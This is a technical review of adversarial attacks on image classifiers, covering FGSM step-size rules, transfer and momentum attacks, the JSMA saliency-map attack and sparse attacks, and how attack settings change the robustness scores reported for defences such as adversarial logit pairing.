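Several rules for choosing α and N are common in work from 2026. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, defines I-FGSM with α = ε/N. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, use ten steps with α = 2.5ε/N, or ε/4, and one random start. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), on vision-language models, and *Fluently Lying* (2026), on object detectors, also use ten steps of ε/4. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measures robustness with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) uses ten steps of 2/255 at two budgets.

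The ratio Nα/ε allows these rules to be compared. The last column gives the share of values that could reach a given edge from a uniform random start, even for attacks that don't use one.

| Rule | Where it appears | Nα/ε | Share able to reach a given edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε/N | *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* | 1 | 50% |
| α = 1/255, N = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) with ε in 255ths | Kurakin and colleagues | 1.25 up to ε = 16/255, then falling towards 1 | 62.5% or less |
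| 10 steps of 2/255, ε = 16/255 | *The Scissors Effect* | 1.25 | 62.5% |
| 40 steps of 0.01, ε = 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 1.33 | 67% |
| 7 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
| 10 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | *The Scissors Effect* | 2.5 | 100% |
| α = 2.5ε/N | Kihara and colleagues | 2.5 | 100% |
| α = ε/4, N = 20 | Durgule | 5 | 100% |

Kihara and colleagues call their rule conventional, and Durgule, *On Success and Simplicity* and *The Scissors Effect* also describe their settings as common practice, but the ratios in these four papers range from 1.25 to 5. In *The Scissors Effect*, the ratio on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10 because the budget doubles while the steps stay the same, which leaves the attack less room for backward steps.

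Making α proportional to ε has the advantage of keeping their ratio the same at every budget. Kihara and colleagues test budgets of 1/255 and below, where a fixed step of 2/255 would carry every pixel beyond the budget at once. They explain the factor of 2.5 as a slight overshoot that makes clipping take effect at every step. This holds for an image as a whole, because about one pixel in eight starts within ε/4 of the edge it moves towards, but not for each pixel, since one that starts in the middle of its allowed range needs four steps to reach the edge.

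A high ratio doesn't guarantee a strong attack, as the steps of 0.07 showed. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* uses ratios from 20 (100 steps of 0.2/255 at ε = 1/255) to 75 (500 steps of 1.2/255 at ε = 8/255). Most of those steps can only refine the result, not extend the attack's reach. The useful number of steps depends on the model. On Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 with α unchanged lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. *Fluently Lying* checks its ten-step results with up to 100 steps, a more direct test than any ratio.

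### One step against many on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with both iterative attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using an undefended Inception v3 and perturbation budgets ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget. Accuracy then changed little until ε = 32, after which it fell slowly, almost to zero at ε = 128. By then, people could not recognise the perturbed images either.

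I-FGSM caused more errors than FGSM when ε was below 48, but larger budgets didn't improve it. FGSM's output is always within the budget, so where FGSM did better, I-FGSM had missed adversarial examples within that budget. The least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

Exact accuracies for Inception v3 appear in the follow-up study by Kurakin and colleagues, which used the same step rule:

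| Attack on the undefended network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| I-FGSM, using the true label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The first two rows are the most directly comparable because they have the same target and budget. At ε = 16, repeated steps lowered accuracy by nearly 29 points more than one step did.

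The 25.9% accuracy under I-FGSM in the follow-up study probably reflects the particular network or implementation, not a general limit of the attack. Dong and colleagues also attacked an Inception v3 at ε = 16, with ten steps of 1.6, and I-FGSM fooled it on all 1,000 images they tried. They had selected images that the network classified correctly, so an equally strong attack in the follow-up study would have brought accuracy close to zero. The maximum displacement can't explain the difference, since its ratio to ε was smaller in Dong and colleagues' attack (1, against 1.25 in the follow-up study).

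### Printed photographs

Attacks that are stronger on a digital file may be weaker once the image has been printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed original and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting. They deliberately did not control the angle or distance, and they did not adapt the attacks to printing or photography. Software used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop each picture, and Inception v3 classified the result.

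To measure how well the perturbations survived, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. They counted the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, and calculated what share of these it classified correctly again once photographed. They ran each test on 102 randomly chosen images, and again on 102 that they had selected because the digital attack had worked with a confidence of at least 80%. The results for ε = 16 were:

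| Attack | Accuracy, digital (random images) | Accuracy, photographed (random images) | Destruction rate (random images) | Destruction rate (selected images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing printed images reversed the attacks' order of strength, with the least-likely-class attack going from by far the strongest on digital images to the weakest on photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb. Their results on selected images support this explanation. When they chose the images that had fooled the classifier most confidently in digital form, FGSM's perturbations became more likely to survive being photographed, while those of the iterative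 attacks became less likely to.

The samples are small, so modest differences mean little, such as the one between the destruction rates of FGSM (46.7%) and I-FGSM (52.4%) on random images at ε = 4. The large gaps at ε = 16 are more convincing, and tests with artificial changes to 1,000 images are consistent with them. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones, and FGSM examples were the most resistant overall.

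### Fitting one model or transferring to others

An attacker with black-box access can craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the real target. As with photographed examples, the perturbation in these transfer attacks must still work when conditions change. In their follow-up study, Kurakin and colleagues crafted examples on one Inception v3 model at ε = 16 and tested them on another that they had trained from a different random initialisation. Among examples that fooled the first network, 56% of those from FGSM also fooled the second, compared with 46% from I-FGSM and 13% from the iterative least-likely-class attack.

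They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the network they are run on. But I-FGSM also fools the first network more often, which offsets much of its lower transfer rate. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every altered image, including those that had not fooled the first network, the second network's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under I-FGSM. The least-likely-class attack still did much worse, at 32%.

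Iteration doesn't always harm transfer. Mądry and colleagues ran a similar test on undefended CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, using two independently initialised copies of the same design. The second copy's accuracy was 32.9% on FGSM examples made from the first, and 6.6% on seven-step PGD examples. With wider networks, the accuracies were 21.3% and 0%. The trade-off between fitting one model and transferring to others therefore depends on the networks, the data and the attack settings.

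### Momentum

Dong and colleagues designed the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) to improve transfer without weakening the attack on the original model. In their account, FGSM "underfits" the model because the loss is not linear over a long step, while I-FGSM "overfits" because it follows the current gradient into pockets of high loss that other models don't share. MI-FGSM combines the current gradient with earlier ones:

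gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇ₓJ(w, xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(w, xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

The running sum starts at g₀ = 0, and the step size is α = ε/N. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating. The decay factor μ is also set by hand. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Suppose μ = 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients in three successive steps are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. I-FGSM moves the pixel down at the third step, but MI-FGSM moves it up because the running sum is still 0.7.

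In the one-dimensional example, momentum makes the attack fail. With ten steps of 0.01, I-FGSM reaches 0.05 and then alternates between 0.04 and 0.05, where the model is wrong. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 passes through this region and finishes at 0.09, where the model is right. Passing through the narrow region is still an advantage for transfer if the region is peculiar to this model.

On real images Dong and colleagues found almost no such cost. They crafted examples on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with ten steps and μ = 1, from 1,000 images that every network in the comparison classified correctly. The table gives the share of images that fooled each network:

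| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

As Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM transferred less well, while MI-FGSM kept a high success rate. MI-FGSM transferred best with μ near 1. Crafting examples on three networks at once, by averaging their logits, improved transfer further. MI-FGSM then fooled Inception v3, which was not among the three, on 87.9% of images, compared with 72.1% for I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues won both attack contests at NIPS 2017 with this method.

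Their evidence for the overfitting explanation is that successive MI-FGSM perturbations pointed in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM. They also offer a simpler explanation, that steadier directions produce a larger total change in Euclidean distance, which may itself help transfer. This is plausible because at α = ε/N any backward step leaves a pixel short of the edge, so I-FGSM uses less of the budget than FGSM. A comparison at a higher Nα/ε would help separate the two explanations.

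MI-FGSM is still the usual starting point for transfer attacks, according to *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026). *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) found that replacing MI-FGSM's fixed step with steps that shrink during the attack made its examples transfer better and made success rates vary less with the number of iterations.

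## The saliency-map attack (JSMA): changing a few inputs by a fixed amount

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few input values, usually taking each to the end of its range, whereas FGSM and its iterative version change almost every value slightly. Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA as a targeted attack toward a chosen class t. At each iteration, the attack ranks the input values by their estimated effect on the output, adds a fixed amount θ to the top two and recomputes the ranking. A second setting, Υ, caps the share of values that may change. Sparse changes are especially useful for data such as malware files, which are harder to alter freely than images.

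### The Jacobian and the two saliency maps

FGSM differentiates the loss, a single number, so it gets one derivative per input value. JSMA differentiates the output for each class separately, which gives a table called the Jacobian, with one row per class and one column per input value. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten classes, the table has 7,840 entries. Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the input, and called it the forward derivative. The CleverHans library computes the same table with one backward pass per class.

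Write Zⱼ for the logit of class j. For each input value i, the attack needs two numbers from the Jacobian:

aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ, the effect on the target class

bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, the combined effect on all other classes

Raising xᵢ helps the attacker if it raises the target's logit and lowers the others in total. The saliency map for increasing values therefore gives each one the score

S⁺(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

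The map for decreasing values reverses both conditions:

S⁻(i) = |aᵢ| · bᵢ if aᵢ < 0 and bᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Because the score is a product, it favours pixels that both strongly raise the target class's output and strongly lower the combined output of the other classes. A pixel with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9, while one with a = 5.9 and b = −0.1 scores only 0.59, although a − b is 6 for both.

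### Searching over pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so they scored pairs instead, adding the derivatives of the two pixels before applying the formula. Their example shows why this helps:

| | a (target class) | b (other classes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel alone | 5 | 0.1 | 0, because b is positive |
| Second pixel alone | −0.5 | −6 | 0, because a is negative |
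| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

In a pair, each pixel makes up for a small flaw in the other. Groups of three or more would allow further combinations, but the number of groups to score grows quickly with group size.

For the increasing version, one iteration consists of these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every pair of values still in the search domain, and select the pair with the highest score.
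3. Add θ to both values, keeping them in the valid range.
4. Remove a value from the domain if it has reached 0 or 1.

The attack stops after the maximum number of iterations, or earlier if the network predicts t or the domain is empty. The published pseudocode has no rule for when pairs remain but none meets the conditions.

The search is greedy and never backtracks, so a pixel that looked useful at the third iteration stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary. The attack checks only whether the label is now t, not whether each change had the effect the derivatives predicted.

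### What softmax does to the score

The formulas in the 2015 paper use class probabilities instead of logits. Taken literally, they make half of the score redundant. Write Fⱼ for the probability of class j. The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel sum to zero:

∂F_t/∂xᵢ + Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0, and therefore bᵢ = −aᵢ

The condition on b now holds whenever the condition on a does, and the score is aᵢ². A pair scores (a_p + a_q)², so the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, provided their sum is positive. Sorting the pixels by target derivative finds this pair without a search over pairs. The example above could not occur, because a pixel with a = 5 would have b = −5, not 0.1. Pairing that pixel with the second would give 4.5² = 20.25, less than the 25 it scores alone.

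In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) define the saliency maps with probabilities and say the attack searches over pairs of pixels because single pixels often fail the condition on the other classes. With probabilities, any pixel that fails that condition also fails the one on the target class, so their explanation fits logits instead.

Papernot and colleagues used logits in their digit experiments. They took the derivatives at the network's last hidden layer, which has one neuron per class, because softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the maps less accurate. They also noted that separate conditions on a and b make sense for logits, which need not sum to one. CleverHans uses logits as well. However, Papernot and colleagues switched to probabilities in a later study of a defence, as they confirmed to Carlini and Wagner, who call the logit version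 JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

In a GitHub discussion, a maintainer of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox acknowledged that its JSMA leaves out the terms for the other classes, and suggested that they might be negligible in many applications. The omission doesn't change the ranking for probabilities, by the identity above, but it can change which pixels the attack selects when it uses logits.

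The choice of layer has a large effect on the number of pixels that the attack changes, and not always in the same direction:

| Study | Data and target class | Pixels changed, logits | Pixels changed, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST, easiest target | 20 | 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST, random target | 56 | 45 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, easiest target | 20 | 25 |
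| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10, random target | 58 | 110 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | MNIST, easiest target | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Wiyatno and Xu | CIFAR-10, easiest target | 42.2 | 15.5 |

Using probabilities works better on MNIST in both studies, but their results conflict on CIFAR-10. A paper that reports a JSMA result without naming the layer therefore omits a search setting that can change the pixel count by a factor of two or three.

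### Weighting the other classes

Using logits also has a weakness, because the sum b counts every class equally. Carlini and Wagner note that JSMA-Z rejects a change that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class may have almost no chance of becoming the prediction.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, start from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

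∂ log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

In this formula, each competing class counts in proportion to its current probability. Weighted JSMA keeps the original product but uses these probabilities as weights in b. Suppose the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 to the first three classes and zero to the rest, and the target is the second class. Brightening a pixel raises the second logit at a rate of 1, lowers the first at a rate of 1, raises the fourth at a rate of 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The unweighted b is −1 + 3 = 2, so JSMA-Z rejects the pixel. The weighted b is 0.5 × (−1) + 0 × 3 = −0.5, so the weighted attack accepts it, and by the formula the target's log-probability would rise.

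Combey and colleagues' second variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by the distance left between the pixel and its maximum. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, however large its derivative, and the original score doesn't account for this limit. They found that both variants were faster than JSMA and changed fewer pixels. They still found pair search better than single-pixel search, although it takes more computation per iteration.

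Using probabilities throughout has a different drawback, because their derivatives vanish when the network is extremely confident. Defensive distillation makes networks this confident. It trains a network on another network's softened probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards, which leaves the logits about T times larger than usual. Wiyatno and Xu tested JSMA and several variants on networks distilled with T = 100. The probability versions succeeded on at most 5% of images and the logit versions on at least 95%. Carlini and Wagner had reported that JSMA-Z failed on such networks too, but Wiyatno and Xu's later successes are stronger evidence.

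### Choosing θ and Υ

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which raises any pixel on the 0-to-1 scale to its maximum in one step. They chose this value because they wanted to change as few pixels as possible and had found that smaller or negative values changed more. Each pixel then changes only once, so the search domain shrinks at every iteration.

The cap Υ, as a percentage, sets the maximum number of iterations for a digit image:

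max_iter = ⌊784 · Υ / (2 · 100)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Papernot and colleagues chose Υ = 14.5% after examining how the success rate grew with the cap. At 14.5%, 97.1% of attacks succeeded, and larger caps added little. The formula then gives 56 iterations, or 112 pixels, which is 14.29% of the image.

Libraries sometimes handle these settings differently. The adversarial-attacks-pytorch library rounds the iteration limit up, which would allow 57 iterations. CleverHans rounds it down, but its default cap is 100%, so by default it doesn't limit the number of changed pixels.

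A larger difference appears when θ is below 1. The original pseudocode removes a pixel from the search domain only when it reaches 0 or 1, so θ is a step size. With θ = 0.1, the attack can raise a black pixel ten times. CleverHans removes each pixel after changing it once, so θ is the most that any pixel can move, which makes it a max-norm budget and part of the threat model.

Under the original rule, a smaller θ also lowers the total brightness that the attack can add. The maximum is 2 · max_iter · θ, which is 112 for θ = 1 but only 11.2 for θ = 0.1. An attack with a small θ may therefore run out of iterations before it has used the changes that Υ nominally permits, much as Nα limits I-FGSM. Anyone comparing values of θ should raise the iteration limit as θ falls and count changed pixels separately.

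Negative values also need care because in the CleverHans source code, a negative θ selects the saliency map for decreasing pixels, but the update then subtracts θ, which increases them. The update also clips only at the minimum, so the result can exceed the valid range. Checking the finished images would reveal the error.

### The MNIST results

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of MNIST test images correctly. They took 30,000 images and aimed each at all nine wrong digits, for 270,000 attacks. With θ = +1 and Υ = 14.5%, 97.10% succeeded. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. The hardest target digits were 1 and 7.

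This result mattered historically because it showed that an attacker could make the network output a chosen wrong label while leaving about 96% of the image unchanged. It is weaker as a measurement of robustness. The choice of Υ relied on the same 97.1% success rate reported as the main result, so the cap was not independent of the result. The 32 pixels are also only an upper limit on how many an attacker needs to change. Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack instead starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules out the least useful ones. On their MNIST network it needed 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 45 or 56 for the two versions of JSMA.

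With θ = −1 and the decreasing map, the success rate over 9,000 attacks fell to 64.7%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information that the network needs to recognise the target digit. The drop may also be partly because most of a digit image is already black, so few pixels can be darkened. The average distortion was slightly lower, at 3.62%, but this average covers only successful attacks and so leaves out the images that were hardest to attack.

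They also tested how visible the changes were by asking people on an online work platform to read the digits. People classified 95.3% of the original images correctly. With θ = +1, they classified about 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% when more had changed. In a separate test of θ, participants read images with θ between −0.7 and +0.7 about as well as the originals, but classified only about 90% correctly at −1 or +1. The value of θ that changes the fewest pixels is therefore not the one that people notice least.

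Wiyatno and Xu saw a similar trade-off in their variant, Maximal JSMA. When they lowered θ from 1 to 0.1 and capped each pixel's total change at 0.5, the average number of changed pixels on MNIST rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the Euclidean distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. The success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. Because θ and the cap changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of θ.

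### Why JSMA does not scale

An input with d values has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and the attack scores all of them at every iteration. CleverHans stores the scores in a d-by-d table, which holds each pair twice:

| Input | Values | Pairs | Score table for one image, at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 35,966,290,503 | 288 GB |

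From MNIST to ImageNet, the number of input values grows by a factor of 342 and the number of pairs by a factor of about 117,000. The iteration limit also grows. At Υ = 14.5%, an ImageNet attack may run for up to 19,444 iterations, each with about 36 billion pairs.

Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet for this reason, and recorded its success rate there as 0%. Dropping the pair search made the attack run, but its success fell sharply. The 0% reflects JSMA's computational demands rather than the network's robustness, since their own sparse attack succeeded on every image, changing 48 pixels on average when any wrong label would do. They also recorded 0% for the probability version, JSMA-F, although it can avoid the pair search by sorting the target derivatives to find the best pair. Their result doesn't show whether JSMA-F would succeed on ImageNet with that shortcut.

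Two backward passes can provide all the Jacobian information the attack needs, even with 1,000 classes. The attack uses the other classes only through the sum of their derivatives, which equals the derivative of their summed logits. One pass for the target's logit and one for the sum of the other logits therefore give every a and b. The pair search still requires a lot of computation.

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have largely abandoned JSMA because it takes so much computation. Its untargeted replacement uses two gradients, one that lowers the current class's score and one that raises the others, and ranks single pixels by a weighted sum of the two instead of searching over pairs. With comparable success rates, the replacement took 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also ran on ImageNet. The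 approximation that makes it faster involves choices of its own, such as multiplying the first gradient by the number of classes and limiting the candidate wrong labels to roughly the square root of that number.

### What Maximal JSMA removes

The original attack needs a target class, a direction, θ and a cap. Wiyatno and Xu first removed the need for a target class. Their non-targeted JSMA selects pixels whose change lowers the true class's score, and it stops at any wrong label. When it increases pixels, it applies the decreasing map to the true class, because that map marks the pixels whose increase would lower that class's score.

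Maximal JSMA also removes the choice of direction. At each iteration it scores every pair for every class under both maps and takes the highest score overall. The highest-scoring entry determines whether the attack increases or decreases the two pixels. The attack keeps a record of earlier changes so that it doesn't move a pixel back and forth, and it stops if no pair qualifies. This requires a larger search. On MNIST, ten classes and 306,936 pairs give about 3.1 million combinations for each map.

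With θ = 1, no cap and derivatives of the probabilities, Maximal JSMA succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, changing 14.9 values on average, and on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images, changing 17.4. Wiyatno and Xu's other comparisons are less favourable to it. On CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 1, which should behave like ordinary ones, it changed 19.1 values, while the original increasing attack changed 15.5. The original attack had an advantage in this comparison because Wiyatno and Xu counted only its easiest target for each image, whereas Maximal JSMA finds a target in a single run.

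Maximal JSMA chooses the direction of the changes automatically, but the user still sets the step size θ and the maximum number of iterations. Wiyatno and Xu also add an optional max-norm budget ε, so that the threat model can limit the size of the changes as well as their number.

### Sparse attacks in 2026

Current sparse evaluations usually fix the number of pixels, k, and let each changed pixel take any colour. The standard test is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of sparse PGD, which follows the gradient, and the third is Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) replaces the three with a single attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS).

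JSMA uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change, but a derivative describes only small changes, and a change from black to white is large. If λ limits how fast the gradient can change as a single greyscale pixel changes, then for a change of θ the derivative aᵢ predicts an effect of size |aᵢ|θ, with an error of up to λθ²/2. At θ = 1, the error can exceed the predicted effect. A smaller θ makes the prediction more reliable, but changing a pixel by the same total amount then takes more steps.

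*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how accurate such predictions are during a search. For newly changed pixels, the correlation between predicted and true effects ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, and from −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The sign of the gradient was more useful than its size. These measurements come from GRS-style searches on colour images, so they don't give JSMA's error rate, but they cast doubt on its practice of making every change it selects using the derivatives.

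GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. At each step it proposes to restore some of them and change the same number of others, and it computes the true loss of the result. It keeps the swap only if the loss improves for the attacker. Unlike JSMA, it can therefore undo an early choice. The gradient guides the proposals in three ways:

- It ranks new pixels to change. GRS follows this ranking loosely, drawing pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is a pixel's standardised score and the "temperature" T is 4.
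- It ranks the changed pixels to restore. This ranking is often more reliable, so GRS follows it more closely, with T = 1.
- Its sign sets each colour channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1.

A pixel four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be proposed as an average one at T = 4, and 55 times as likely at T = 1. GRS also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

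The table gives the robust accuracy that remains after 10,000 iterations of each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Network | k | Better sparse PGD run | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, defended in the max norm (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, defended in the Euclidean norm (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
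| CIFAR-10, defended against sparse changes (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, defended in the max norm (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it in 17 of 18 such settings, and significantly stronger in 8. The exception was the network defended in the Euclidean norm. GRS needs less than half the ensemble's maximum computation, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5 times as fast as the three attacks run in full.

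Checking each swap against the true loss mattered most. When GRS accepted every proposal instead, robust accuracy was 9 to 29 points higher. The comparison omits JSMA but includes GreedyPixel, which, like JSMA, adds pixels one at a time and never revises them. On the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, GreedyPixel left 48% to 69% of images unbroken, while GRS left 3% to 12%. GreedyPixel is an imperfect stand-in for JSMA because it ranks the pixels once, on the original image, while JSMA recomputes its ranking at every iteration.

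GRS still has hand-set parameters, but they were chosen on images not used for the final results. Tests on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using three networks, determined the temperature for new pixels, the rule for setting colours and the schedule for the number of swaps. A comparison of nine variants on the first 500 ImageNet validation images, using two networks, then led to the lower temperature for restoring pixels and the rule against repeats. The final results come from CIFAR-10 images 2000 to 3999 and ImageNet images 1000 to 1999.

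This separation lets us check whether the tuning carried over. The changes selected on ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points on the tuning images, and by 2.3 and 2.8 points on new images with the same two networks. On three networks not used in the selection, the drops were smaller, from 0.9 to 1.6 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant. A poor setting would have weakened the attack by more than these changes strengthened it. Using a temperature of 1 instead of 4 for new pixels raised robust accuracy on the tuning images from 7.4% to 13.0% for one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% for the other.

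## How attack settings change robustness scores and comparisons

Hand-set step sizes and step counts can determine whether a defence appears to work. They can also determine whether a new attack appears to beat an old one, because researchers often run the two under different settings.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Ordinary adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, teaches the network only that the two images share a label. For m images xᵢ with adversarial versions x̃ᵢ, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

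J + (λ/m) · Σᵢ D(Z(xᵢ), Z(x̃ᵢ))

J is the usual adversarial training loss, D measures the difference between two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the added term.

On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack for their defence, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 0.7% for an undefended network. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of targeted attack, with ε up to 16/255, steps of up to 2/255 and at most ten steps. At those limits the maximum displacement Nα is only 1.25 times ε, so the attacks could reach the ε limit with little margin.

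In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then reduced an ALP network's accuracy to 0.6% under the same threat model. The two figures may come from different training recipes. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out that this network had learned to classify from clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended ALP with a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

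Mosbach and colleagues attacked another ALP network released by Kannan and colleagues, this one trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At ε = 16/255, its accuracy was 31.8% against ten steps of 2/255. Accuracy fell to 10.0% against 400 steps of 4/255, and to 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 random starts. A network trained only on adversarial examples, without ALP, fell from 25.5% to 16.3% under the same changes. The ALP network was therefore more accurate than the other network under the ten-step attack but less accurate under the stronger one.

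### Default and tuned PGD on eight networks

Mosbach and colleagues also tested two defences from the same 2018 paper that take less compute and don't require adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to two randomly chosen, unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

For each dataset they searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for PGD, then repeated a strong setting from many random starts. On the 0-to-255 scale, the settings were:

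- **MNIST, ε = 76.5:** 40 steps of 2.55 by default, and 200 steps of 50 after tuning.
- **CIFAR-10, ε = 16:** 10 steps of 2 by default, and 400 steps of 4 after tuning.

The table gives the remaining accuracy on 1,000 random test images. "Half" and "full" refer to the share of adversarial examples in adversarial training.

| Defence | MNIST, default | MNIST, tuned | MNIST, tuned, 10,000 starts | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | CIFAR-10, tuned, 100 starts |
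|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, classification loss on clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial training + ALP | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Half adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
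| Full adversarial training + ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing ranked first of the eight under the default attack and sixth under the strongest. On MNIST, the two low-compute defences lost 58 and 66 points between the default and the strongest attack, while the four adversarially trained networks lost 7 to 11. A default attack therefore overstates the robustness of some defences more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from published scores would not correct them.

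Adding ALP to full adversarial training appeared to help on both datasets under the default attack, but appeared to hurt slightly under the strongest attack. The differences under the strongest attack are only 2.3 and 0.3 points on 1,000 images, so they are weak evidence that ALP hurts, but they remove most of the evidence that it helps.

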